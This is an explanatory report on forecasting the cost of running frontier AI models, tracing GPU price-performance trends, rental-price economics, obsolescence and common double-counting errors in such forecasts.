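# Forecasting Frontier AI Inference Costs from Past Declines in Compute Rental Prices

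## What is being forecast, and the four premises behind it

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer a user's question or do a job. This takes time on specialised chips, which costs money. Forecasters want to predict that cost some years ahead for frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date. One common method is to assume that computing will keep getting cheaper at the rate it has in the past.

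The method predates today's language models. Grace (2015) estimated in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* that the hourly price of computing fell tenfold about every four years. By one guess, the human brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. Hardware that fast cost about $100,000 an hour in 2015, and three more tenfold drops would make it as cheap as a person earning $100 an hour by 2027. More recently, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) calculated in *From AGI to ASI* that a workload costing $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

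### How a chip produces an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of text. An average word takes one or two tokens, and sellers usually charge per million. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, follows the computation step by step for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the first stage, prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the request in parallel and store the results in memory. In the second, decoding, they generate the reply one token at a time, and at each step they must move the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory to the processors.

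That move takes as long for one user as for several hundred. Operators therefore answer many users in one batch, and the cost per token drops as the batch grows. On a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with requests of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, the cost stops falling at about 870 simultaneous users. After fitting its calculation to measured runs, Epoch AI estimates that such a rack produces 400,000 tokens a second, or roughly 20 million tokens per chip per hour. Hourly output per chip also depends on the length of the requests. With requests of 128,000 tokens, which long programming sessions can reach, the same chips would produce about a fortieth as many tokens.

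### Who owns the chips, and on what terms others use them

Firms rent computing by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one graphics processing unit (GPU) for one hour. Most AI models run on GPUs. The rental price is what a renter pays per GPU-hour for a named chip under stated contract terms.

A firm that sells access to a model does not need to own any chips. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, describe a chain in which users pay a model firm, which buys GPU-hours from a cloud company. The cloud company may be a hyperscaler (a very large general provider such as Amazon or Microsoft) or a neocloud (a smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips). OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, whereas Google, Meta and xAI run models on their own chips. Companies that own chips can also rent them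 to other model firms. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would spend tens of billions of dollars leasing computing from xAI, a direct competitor, according to Contrary Research's *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive the AI Boom*.

Rental terms vary. The on-demand price is the posted price without any commitment, the spot price is for interruptible or leftover capacity, and the contract price is one that the two sides negotiate for a fixed term. The contract length, the period for which the renter commits to pay, runs from one month to five years in the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a firm of chip-industry analysts. Outsiders see only part of this market because most deals are private, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*. AIMultiple's *GPU index*, which gathers posted prices from 52 providers, leaves out negotiated and multi-year contracts.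 Posted prices for a single chip also vary widely. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of an AI research assistant, lists on-demand prices from September 2026 for the H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024: about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist clouds, and about $7 to $11 at hyperscalers.

### What "cheaper computing" can mean

Price-performance is a chip's computing performance per dollar of its purchase price. Long-run charts of hardware progress usually plot it. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, divides a chip's theoretical peak speed by its purchase price and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings.

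In economics, a chip's user cost is the rent that just covers the owner's interest, the chip's loss of value and its running costs. The largest part is often easy to approximate by spreading the purchase price over the hours of the chip's working life. AI Impacts, the forecasting project that published Grace's estimate, did the reverse, calculating that hardware that costs $100 an hour and lasts three years would cost $2.6 million upfront. When supply cannot grow quickly, owners can charge more than user cost, and the excess is called scarcity rent.

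A fair comparison between chips that work at different speeds requires the price of computation, which is the hourly rental price divided by the useful work the chip does in an hour. The purchase price and the rental price alone don't account for speed. Two hypothetical chips, with round numbers, show how much these three prices can differ.

| | Older chip | Newer chip |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $40,000 | $60,000 |
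| Peak speed (older chip = 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Price-performance (older chip = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| User cost per hour | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Scarcity rent per hour | $0.00 | $1.50 |
| Rental price per GPU-hour | $2.00 | $4.50 |
| Useful work per hour, in units of 10¹⁷ operations | 4 | 10 |
| Price of computation, per unit | $0.50 | $0.45 |

Price-performance has doubled, which by itself would halve the price of computation from $0.50 to $0.25. But useful work has risen only two and a half times while peak speed has tripled, because memory often limits decoding and a faster processor doesn't change that. With this smaller gain, the price would be $0.30. The scarcity rent raises it to $0.45, a tenth below where it started, while the rental price per GPU-hour has more than doubled.

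Prices for model output need a similar distinction. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a set level of performance at a given date. Frontier inference cost is the cost of running the best model of the day on the tasks people use it for. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives examples of both. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021, and three years later a model with the same score on a standard exam for language models cost $0.06, a thousandth as much. OpenAI's leading model at that later date, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, so the price of a frontier token had not fallen. OpenAI also bills for o1's reasoning tokens, which the user never sees.

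### The argument and its premises

One identity connects the hardware to the bill:

**price of a task = computation per task × price of computation × (1 + seller's markup)**

Computation per task is the number of tokens the model processes multiplied by the operations each token takes. For GPT-5, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and 100,000 to a million tokens for a programming task that would take a person an hour. At 200 billion operations per token and 500,000 tokens, the task takes 10¹⁷ operations, which is one unit in the table above. That costs $0.50 on the older chip. With a markup of 100 percent, which matches Epoch AI's guess at OpenAI's margin, the user pays $1.00.

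The markup needs its own term because a price can change even when the technology doesn't. For this reason, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* relies on the prices of open models. Anyone with chips can serve these models, so competition should keep their prices near cost.

The extrapolation from past declines then comes down to four premises:

1. Chips will keep giving more performance per dollar at the past rate.
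2. Rental prices will fall in step, so that the price of computation drops as fast as price-performance rises.
3. The cost of a token will fall with rental prices.
4. The computation that a frontier task needs, and the seller's markup, will stay where they are.

If all four premises hold, the price of a frontier task falls exactly as fast as chips improve. Genewein and colleagues use a hardware improvement rate of 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the $1.00 task would cost about nine cents after six years.

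Their own headline figure is a much steeper decline, by a factor of four a year. They multiply the hardware gain by a gain of about three times a year from more efficient algorithms, then round down. Hardware alone would bring the cost of their $1 billion workload to about $88 million in six years, so most of the proportional reduction to a quarter of a million dollars comes from software. They also apply the rate to a fixed workload and warn that more advanced systems might need much more computation. They therefore reject premise 4, and their calculation does not by itself give a price for frontier AI in 2032.

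Forecasts differ in which premises they need. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projects that the total cost of owning computing power equal to one H100 will fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. For a company that buys its own chips, this follows from premise 1 and some assumptions about running costs. For a company that rents, the forecast also needs premise 2, and rental prices can rise. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 per GPU-hour between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

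Mistakes in the premises can also offset one another. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, much faster than chips have improved, because algorithms and competition added to the hardware gains. A forecaster who relied only on premise 3 would have been too pessimistic about the cost of a fixed level of capability. Premise 4 makes a forecast too optimistic if frontier models need ever longer reasoning to do their best work. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that they do, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level falls fast and that his argument rests on little data.

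### Two meanings of a fixed hardware budget

People often ask what a fixed hardware budget will be able to run in some later year. The phrase can mean a fixed sum of money for renting or a fixed set of chips, and a change in rents affects the two very differently. Suppose the budget is $1 million, the chip is the older one in the table, and the budget holder runs the model itself and so pays no markup. Each GPU-hour completes four tasks. (These numbers too are illustrative.)

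At $2.00 per GPU-hour, $1 million rents 500,000 GPU-hours, enough for 2 million tasks. The same money covers 4 million tasks if the rent falls to $1.00, or 1.33 million if it rises to $3.00. The renter can also move to a newer chip whenever computation on it costs less.

The same $1 million buys 25 chips at $40,000 each. Running day and night, they provide 219,000 GPU-hours and complete 876,000 tasks a year, though the owner must also pay for power and upkeep. Changes in rental prices and new generations of hardware don't affect how many tasks these chips complete. Only better software or better models can increase the number. If a new model does the same task with half the computation, the 25 chips complete about 1.75 million tasks a year.

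When rents rise, an owner that uses its chips for its own model gives up more income. The 25 chips could earn $438,000 a year from other users at $2.00 per chip per hour, and $657,000 at $3.00. The rental value of the chip time used for each task rises from $0.50 to $0.75. This increase doesn't appear on an invoice, but a company has to count it when deciding whether to serve a model or rent out its chips. A developer with a long fixed-price contract is in a similar position until the contract ends, if it may sublet the chips.

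### Why the number matters

The cost of inference determines how many copies of a capable system can run at once. For GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on usage statistics and what the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI seemed to have for running models could produce. It divided that by the number of tokens that match a human working day to get 7 million "digital workers" for the tasks the model can do, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The model did an hour-long task for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 in pay for a software engineer.

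When each task needs more computation, a fixed set of chips can run proportionally fewer copies of a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a model needs a hundred times as much computation per task, the same chips can take on one percent as many tasks. Running each copy faster also reduces the number of copies. Dean estimates that 1,000 inference chips of a kind he expects for 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Estimates of how fast AI could accelerate its own development depend on these quantities. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one frontier developer's present computing could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

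Cost also determines who can use such systems and when. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines with human-like performance to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace thought someone would pay $1 million for one. If costs fall tenfold every four years, that difference moves the date by twelve years. Falling rents would make a given system affordable on smaller budgets. But Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely, because it roughly estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. A shortage would raise the price of frontier access and leave everyday users with smaller, cheaper models.

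## How fast chips have gained performance per dollar

Premise 1 is that chips' performance per dollar will keep growing at its past rate. Moore's law is a prediction about the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up circuits) on a chip, though people often use the name for this rate. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. His prediction doesn't cover price, so it would hold whether a chip with twice as many transistors cost the same or twice as much.

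### From transistor counts to the price of computing

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, connects the technology to costs with an identity:

**cost per transistor = processing cost per square millimetre of silicon × square millimetres per transistor**

For decades, the area of a transistor shrank while the cost of manufacturing each unit of chip area barely rose. Roughly every three years, manufacturers introduced equipment that made features 30 percent narrower, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The new equipment cost more, but manufacturers offset most of that by occasionally moving to larger wafers, the silicon discs they cut into chips. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by half every three years, or 21 percent a year. From the mid-1990s, new equipment came every two years, which implies a fall of almost 30 percent a year.

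Then the savings shrank. Intel had expected to move to larger wafers with the generation it introduced in 2012, but the industry never adopted them. By Intel's figures, processing a given area of silicon cost 2.5 times as much in 2014 as in 2002. The cost of a transistor still fell ninefold in those twelve years, but that is only about 17 percent a year. Companies that design chips and pay others to make them complained that their cost per transistor had stopped falling or had even risen. Nvidia and AMD skipped a generation of manufacturing technology, waiting five years to move their GPUs off the process they had adopted in 2011.

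The cost of computing also depends on more than the cost of transistors. Until about 2004, smaller transistors also switched faster, so buyers got more speed as well as savings. After that, chips ran too hot for clock speeds to keep rising, so makers put several processors on each chip, which only helps software that can divide its work among them.

The economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computing over two centuries. Epoch AI quotes his 2001 estimate that the instructions per second a dollar buys doubled every 1.6 years, which is a tenfold gain in a little over five years. The other estimates in Epoch AI's list range from five years to almost fifteen for a tenfold gain, depending on the processors and the kind of arithmetic. All of these estimates are slower than the tenfold gain every four years that Grace used in 2015.

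### Why the price indexes disagreed

Government statistics were long consistent with the engineers' account. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's price index for computers, *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers*, prices fell at annual rates between 18 and 35 percent in nine of the eleven quarters from spring 1978 to the end of 1980. But by the early 2010s another official series, the producer price index for microprocessors (the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers), was hardly falling. If that series was accurate, premise 1 had already failed for the most important chips of the day.

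The producer price index used the matched-model method. Statisticians compare the price of each chip with the price of the same chip one period earlier, then average the changes. This works if sellers mark down old chips when better ones come out. Suppose a chip costs $200, and a year later its maker launches one that is twice as fast, also for $200. If the old chip drops to $100, the index correctly falls by half. If the old chip stays at $200, the index doesn't move, even though $200 now buys twice the performance.

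Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it launched in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters of launch, but did so for only about a fifth of those it launched between 2010 and 2012. Intel may really have charged the list price for ageing chips, or it may have given large customers discounts that outsiders couldn't see. In both cases, a matched-model index understates how fast the price of a given level of performance fell.

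Their alternative was a quality-adjusted index, which economists call hedonic. It pools all the chips on sale in two neighbouring years, old and new, and fits an equation:

**ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)**

The coefficient *d* measures how much the price changed for a chip of unchanged performance. It varies a lot from year to year. For 2012 to 2013 it was −0.251, a fall of about 22 percent, and for 2010 to 2011 it was −1.027, a fall of 64 percent. Byrne and colleagues measured performance by scores on a standard set of test programs. They used only prices from each chip's first four quarters on the market, before list prices had much time to diverge from what buyers paid. They also ran the regression with technical characteristics, such as clock speed and core count, in place of the test scores.

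| Average yearly change in microprocessor prices | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index (matched-model) | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Quality-adjusted, by test scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Quality-adjusted, by technical characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The three indexes agree until 2004 and then diverge. Byrne and colleagues trust the test scores, because the characteristics would imply that chips didn't improve at all between 2010 and 2013, which they find hard to believe. Flamm thinks the slowdown was real. He argues that a chip's features affect its production cost as well as its speed, so a regression that includes only speed attributes some of their effect to the passage of time. In a market he simulated, the true price fell by $10, but a regression on speed alone estimated a $75 fall. He also points to memory chips, which Intel's pricing doesn't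 affect. Contract prices for the main type of computer memory exported from Korea fell about 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, and then hardly changed until 2016.

For forecasting the cost of computation, a simpler calculation avoids much of this dispute. Byrne and colleagues report that the performance of new desktop processors rose 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, down from 60 percent in the 1990s, and that launch prices fell about 11 percent a year. Together these give 45 percent more performance per dollar each year, or a 31 percent fall in the price of a unit of performance. Their index falls faster because buyers of desktop chips paid a premium for speed. In most years after 2007, a chip that was 1 percent faster sold for about 2.6 percent more. Someone who can spread work over many chips has much less reason to pay that premium. So the price of processor performance probably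 kept falling, but less steeply than the 42 percent in the table, and the speed gains that drove the decline were slowing.

### The record for GPUs

Extra processors on a chip help less when software can't divide its work among them. Neural networks mostly avoid this problem because their arithmetic consists of huge numbers of multiplications that GPUs can do in parallel.

In 2022 Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that peak speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For 26 models that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, though the small sample left a wide 95 percent interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI preferred a figure of about 2.5 years because it suspected that laboratories had been spending more on better chips, and it called a doubling time below two years implausible. Our World in Data's *Scaling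 up* (2025) still gives the 2.5-year figure.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is below that limit. In 2026, Epoch AI calculated the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the chips sold by the total spending on them, in constant 2025 dollars. This method weights each chip by its share of spending, whereas the 2022 study counted every chip model equally, regardless of sales.

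Chips gained an estimated 49 percent in performance per dollar each year, with a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Without the correction for inflation, the gain is 45 percent a year.

A 49 percent yearly gain in performance per dollar means that the price of a given amount of performance falls by 33 percent a year, since 1 ÷ 1.49 = 0.67. The interval becomes a fall of 26 to 40 percent. If the 49 percent were mistaken for the yearly fall in price, a $1.00 task would appear to cost less than two cents after six years, instead of nine.

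The 49 percent is also an average of two very different periods. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and its close relative, the H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The two main Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, offer about 1.8 and 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. By the last quarter of 2025 these two accounted for 79 percent of spending, so the switch was mostly over. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that average performance per dollar rose by less than 3 percent that quarter.

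Twelve quarters with one change of generation are not much to build a forecast on. The first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40 percent a year, well below the fitted trend. A longer comparison gives some support to the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is about 200 times as fast. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, which over nine years also comes to 49 percent a year. But this figure also depends on the starting point, because starting with Nvidia's V100 instead leaves out a large jump. The V100 introduced circuits built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks in 2017, which made it about six times as fast as the P100. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives $92 per trillion operations a second for the V100 and $18 for the B200, a Blackwell chip from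 2024. Between those two, performance per dollar grew by only about 26 percent a year.

### How number formats change the rate

Chips can store each number in a neural network with more or fewer bits. Using half as many bits makes the numbers less precise, but it halves the data a chip has to move from memory and usually doubles the operations it can do per second. Successive generations of AI chips have tended to support shorter formats, from 32 bits down to 16, 8 and now 4.

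The same chips can give very different trends depending on the number format used to measure them. In Epoch AI's hardware data, Zheng and colleagues found that the cost per unit of performance fell 30 percent a year when every chip was measured at 16 bits, and 41 percent a year when each was measured at the shortest format it supports directly. Earlier estimates varied in a similar way. In a 2019 study that Epoch AI cites, GPU performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, but every 1.8 years for a special 16-bit operation. Epoch AI distrusted the faster figure because it came from only nine data points.

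Epoch AI's 49 percent figure excludes most of this effect. Its measure multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise the result. The figure is therefore closest to the 16-bit trend, as the conversions below show.

| Estimate | Gain per dollar, per year | Fall in price, per year | Cost after six years of what costs $1.00 now |
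|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | 33% | 25% | $0.18 |
| Epoch AI 2022, machine-learning GPUs | 40% | 28% | $0.13 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 16-bit | 43% | 30% | $0.12 |
| Epoch AI 2026, weighted by spending | 49% | 33% | $0.09 |
| Zheng and colleagues, shortest format | 69% | 41% | $0.04 |

The two recent estimates for a constant format, 30 and 33 percent, are close to each other and to the 1.5-fold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues assume. But both estimates rely on Epoch AI's data, so neither independently confirms the other. For a forecast of several years, 25 to 33 percent seems a reasonable range for the yearly fall in cost that has come from hardware alone.

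The 41 percent rate is riskier to project because precision can't keep halving. Running a model at 4 bits instead of 16 saves money if the answers stay good enough, but that change uses two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Zheng and colleagues use the 30 percent rate for their projections.

Price-performance leaves out electricity, but the energy used per 16-bit operation has fallen similarly, by one estimate about 31 percent a year. Power costs therefore shouldn't by themselves have held back the fall in the cost of computation.

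### Peak speeds, in-house chips and the end of the series

All the GPU estimates above use the peak speed from a chip's specification sheet, which no chip sustains for long in real use. If chips always delivered 40 percent of their peak, the price of useful work would still fall exactly as fast as the price of peak performance. The trend misleads only if that share changes from one generation to the next, as it did for the two hypothetical chips compared earlier, where memory held the newer one back. A staff note from the Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's data, is somewhat reassuring because it shows the cost of leading GPUs falling per unit of memory bandwidth (how much data a chip can move from memory each second) as well as per unit of speed. But bandwidth per dollar can improve at a different rate from speed per dollar, and neither measures the performance chips deliver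 when they serve a model.

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI had no market price for them. It used roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas for Nvidia's chips it used the price to outside buyers, which includes Nvidia's large margin. On these prices, Google's TPU v6e has almost 6 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 has more than 4 times, but a customer who rents either chip also pays Google's or Amazon's markup.

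Including Google's chips inflates the level of the series but apparently not its growth, since they were already part of the mix in 2023. The average performance per dollar of the Nvidia chips that can be separated out in Epoch AI's table (the A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300) rose about 2.8-fold from the first quarter to the last, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips. A forecaster can therefore use the growth rate for rented Nvidia hardware, but shouldn't assume that outside customers can buy compute as cost-effective as Google's chips.

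A more serious objection is that the series ends in 2025, and memory and server prices rose sharply in 2026. As a rough guide to the change, the official price index for computers fell at an annual rate of 2.4 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and then rose at a rate of 13.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Extending Epoch AI's series might not show a similar rise for AI chips, because it gives every chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for its whole life, based on what buyers paid when it began to ship in volume. Byrne and colleagues also had good reasons to prefer early prices, which track the technology and avoid stale price lists. But in a shortage, the price of a chip already on the market can rise, and a series of launch prices doesn't include that increase.

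How much this matters for premise 1 depends on whether prices rise once or keep rising. If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, a single 20 percent increase in chip prices would cancel about five and a half months of progress. If prices for equivalent chips rose by 20 percent every year, the yearly gain would drop from 49 percent to 24 percent.

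## How rental prices follow chip prices when supply is ample

Premise 2 is that the price of computation falls as fast as chips improve. This relies on competition, because without it owners could keep the savings from better chips. If owners compete and can buy as many chips as they want, rents should stay close to user cost.

### What an owner has to charge

Suppose a company buys a chip for $40,000, rents it out for a year and then sells it for $28,000. The chip has lost $12,000 of its value. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the company has also given up $4,000 that it could have earned by lending the money. If power, hosting and upkeep cost another $2,000, it needs $18,000 in rent to break even. And if customers rent the chip for only 70 percent of the year's 8,760 hours, each rented hour has to bring in $2.94. In general:

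**user cost per GPU-hour = [purchase price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value) + yearly running costs] ÷ (8,760 × share of hours rented)**

For a used chip, the current resale value replaces the purchase price.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified estimate of the hourly cost of an A800, a version of an older Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. It spreads the chip's price of 120,000 yuan (about $17,000) over three years of constant use, which comes to 64 cents an hour. Power and maintenance bring the total to 79 cents, while large cloud companies charged $2.82 to $5.64 for similar computing. But the estimate leaves out interest, staff, networking and the server that houses the chip, and it assumes that the chip is never idle, so the gap doesn't show how much of the cloud price is profit.

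Feng and Stiller include most of these items in their calculation for an eight-GPU server. They assumed the inputs and checked them against public prices, but not against any supplier's financial records.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $285,000 plus 18% for networking and storage = $336,300, repaid over five years at 9.33% interest | $87,200 |
| Operations | 3.5% of $336,300 | $11,800 |
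| Hosting | $150 per kilowatt per month × 10.2 kilowatts × 1.1 × 12 months | $20,200 |
| Total | | $119,200 |

The capital charge is the level yearly payment that repays the loan with interest: $336,300 × 0.0933 ÷ (1 − 1.0933⁻⁵). Eight GPUs provide 70,080 GPU-hours a year, so the total comes to $1.70 per GPU-hour at full use. At 70 percent use it is $2.43, which Feng and Stiller round to $2.40. Electricity would add about 19 cents per GPU-hour for a server drawing its full 10.2 kilowatts at their price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

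The share of hours rented affects user cost as much as most of the technical inputs do. User cost per rented hour is $1.89 when 90 percent of hours are rented and $3.40 when 50 percent are. A surge in demand therefore lowers the cost of each rented hour at first, because the same yearly cost is spread over more hours. If rents still rise during a boom, rising user cost is probably not the main reason, unless chips have become more expensive.

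### What falling rents do to the first year

A level payment makes sense only if the server can earn as much in its fifth year as in its first. Suppose instead that rents fall 25 percent a year, the slow end of the 25 to 33 percent range that chip prices suggest. The owner then has to recover more of the cost early. If *C* is the first year's capital charge, the five charges must together be worth the purchase price, after discounting each later payment for interest:

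**C × (1/1.0933 + 0.75/1.0933² + 0.75²/1.0933³ + 0.75³/1.0933⁴ + 0.75⁴/1.0933⁵) = $336,300**

The bracket adds up to 2.47, so *C* is about $136,000 instead of $87,000.

| Year | Level capital charge | Capital charge falling 25% a year | Value of the server at year's end, with falling charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $87,200 | $136,100 | $231,500 |
| 2 | $87,200 | $102,100 | $151,000 |
| 3 | $87,200 | $76,600 | $88,600 |
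| 4 | $87,200 | $57,400 | $39,400 |
| 5 | $87,200 | $43,100 | $0 |

The user-cost formula gives the same result. If charges fall over time, the server loses 31.1 percent of its value in the first year. Adding 9.33 percent interest brings the user cost to 40.5 percent of $336,300, or $136,000. If charges stayed level, the server would lose only 16.6 percent of its value in that year.

Even $136,000 is too low as a guide to rents, because it is calculated as if only the capital part of the rent falls. Customers pay a single rent, and if all of it falls by 25 percent a year while hosting and operating costs stay the same, the server must earn about $186,000 in its first year to break even. That is $2.65 per GPU-hour at full use, or $3.79 at 70 percent use. The usual level-payment calculation gives $2.43, more than a third below the $3.79 break-even rent for a new chip.

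Expectations about progress therefore affect today's rents. If owners expected a decline of 33 percent a year instead of 25, the first year's capital charge would be about $156,000. They would delay buying until rents on new chips covered that charge. News of faster progress can temporarily raise rents relative to purchase prices, even though it means computation will be cheaper later. When progress is steady, rents fall at the same rate as purchase prices, but progress from 2023 to 2025 was far from steady.

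### Why better chips lower the rent on old ones

The 25 percent decline assumed for the market would come from competition from newer chips. Of the two hypothetical chips compared earlier, the older does four units of work an hour and rents for $2.00, or $0.50 a unit, while the newer does ten units an hour. If competition among the newer chip's owners lowers its rent to its user cost of $3.00 an hour, a unit of work on it costs $0.30. No one will then pay more than $0.30 a unit on the older chip, so its rent can't stay above 4 × $0.30 = $1.20 an hour.

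The old chip works as well as before, but its rent has dropped 40 percent, as much as the price of computation. Economists call this loss of value obsolescence. More generally, the rent on an old chip equals the work it does per hour times the market price of that work. Because the work per hour is constant, the rent has to fall at the same rate as the price of computation.

The owner may have paid a price that only made sense at a rent of $2.00 an hour, but that money is already spent, so any rent above running costs is better than switching the chip off. The chip's resale value falls to reflect the loss. A buyer who expected this would have insisted on higher rents in the early years, as in the server example.

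Real chips differ in more than speed, so the match is rarely exact. An old chip with too little memory for the latest models would lose rental value faster than this rule implies, while one that suits small models well might lose value more slowly.

### How long a chip is worth running

Analysts disagree about how long to assume a chip will last. Zhuang and colleagues use three years, as AI Impacts did in its older estimate, while Feng and Stiller use five. For Feng and Stiller's server at 70 percent use, the choice has these effects (the seven-year case is added for comparison):

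| Working life | Rent per GPU-hour if rents stay level | First-year rent per GPU-hour if rents fall 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.38 | $4.31 |
| 5 years | $2.43 | $3.79 |
| 7 years | $2.03 | $3.73 |

If rents fall over time, extending a chip's assumed life from five years to seven lowers the first-year rent by only six cents, because the chip earns so little in its last years. The level-payment method, in which the assumed life makes a big difference, therefore overstates how much the dispute over chip life matters for the rent on new chips. A three-year life would still change the rent considerably, whether because the hardware failed or because customers were unwilling to use old chips.

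Falling rents also limit a chip's useful life. Hosting and operations cost about 65 cents per rented hour at 70 percent use. A rent that starts at $3.79 and falls by a quarter each year drops below that in the eighth year, or a little sooner if electricity is included. Until then, a working chip still earns more than it costs to run, even if its book value is zero.

The three-year assumption may be popular because it roughly accounts for obsolescence. Repaying the server in three equal annual payments costs about $134,000 a year. If it is instead repaid over five years, with capital charges falling by 25 percent a year, the first-year charge is nearly the same, at $136,000. An analyst should use only one of these adjustments, because shortening the server's life for obsolescence and also letting rents fall counts the same loss twice.

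### Counting one trend twice

Forecasts of the price of computation can contain a similar error. In the two-chip example, the old chip's rent fell from $2.00 to $1.20, so a renter who kept it paid $0.30 for a unit of work instead of $0.50. A renter who switched to the new chip also paid $0.30 per unit. Both saved 40 percent because the new chip forced down the rent on the old one.

A forecaster who applies one discount because old chips get cheaper and another because new chips get better counts the same decline twice. That gives $0.50 × 0.6 × 0.6 = $0.18, a price that neither chip offers. The error compounds over time. Counting a yearly decline of 25 percent twice would bring the cost of a $1.00 task down to about 3 cents instead of 18 after six years.

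The mistake is easy to make when one figure comes from a chart of rents for a named chip and the other from a study of performance per dollar. But if better software gets more tokens out of the same computation, that gain can be multiplied by the fall in the price of computation, because the chip's rent doesn't already include it.

### What cloud companies charged before the AI boom

Companies rented out ordinary computers for years before AI chips became the market's main focus, so there is historical data on how rental prices follow chip prices. In *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021) studied Amazon, the largest provider. They used archived web pages to collect the hourly on-demand prices of 55 types of virtual machine (a share of a server that a customer can use like a separate computer) from 2009 to the end of 2016. They ran the same kind of quality-adjusted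 regression that two of them had used for microprocessors, this time comparing neighbouring quarters and controlling for processor power, memory, disk space, operating system and location.

According to the study's summary, prices for machines of equal quality fell 5.1 percent a year until the end of 2013 and 10.5 percent a year afterwards, averaging 6.9 percent over the whole period. The study's index fell further, from 100 to 48.72, which works out to about 9 percent a year overall and about 14 percent after 2013. By either measure, the decline was much slower than the roughly 31 percent a year for desktop processor performance.

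Prices also moved in jumps. The index didn't change in 20 of the 31 quarterly comparisons. About two-thirds of the total proportional decline came in two quarters, the first of 2014 and the first of 2016, with no change in the seven quarters between them. Forecasters who fitted a trend to two or three years of this series could have found very different rates of decline, depending on which years they used.

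Prices for other services fell faster. The quality-adjusted price of Amazon's database service fell more than 11 percent a year from 2010 to 2016, and the price of storage fell about 17 percent a year from 2009 to 2016.

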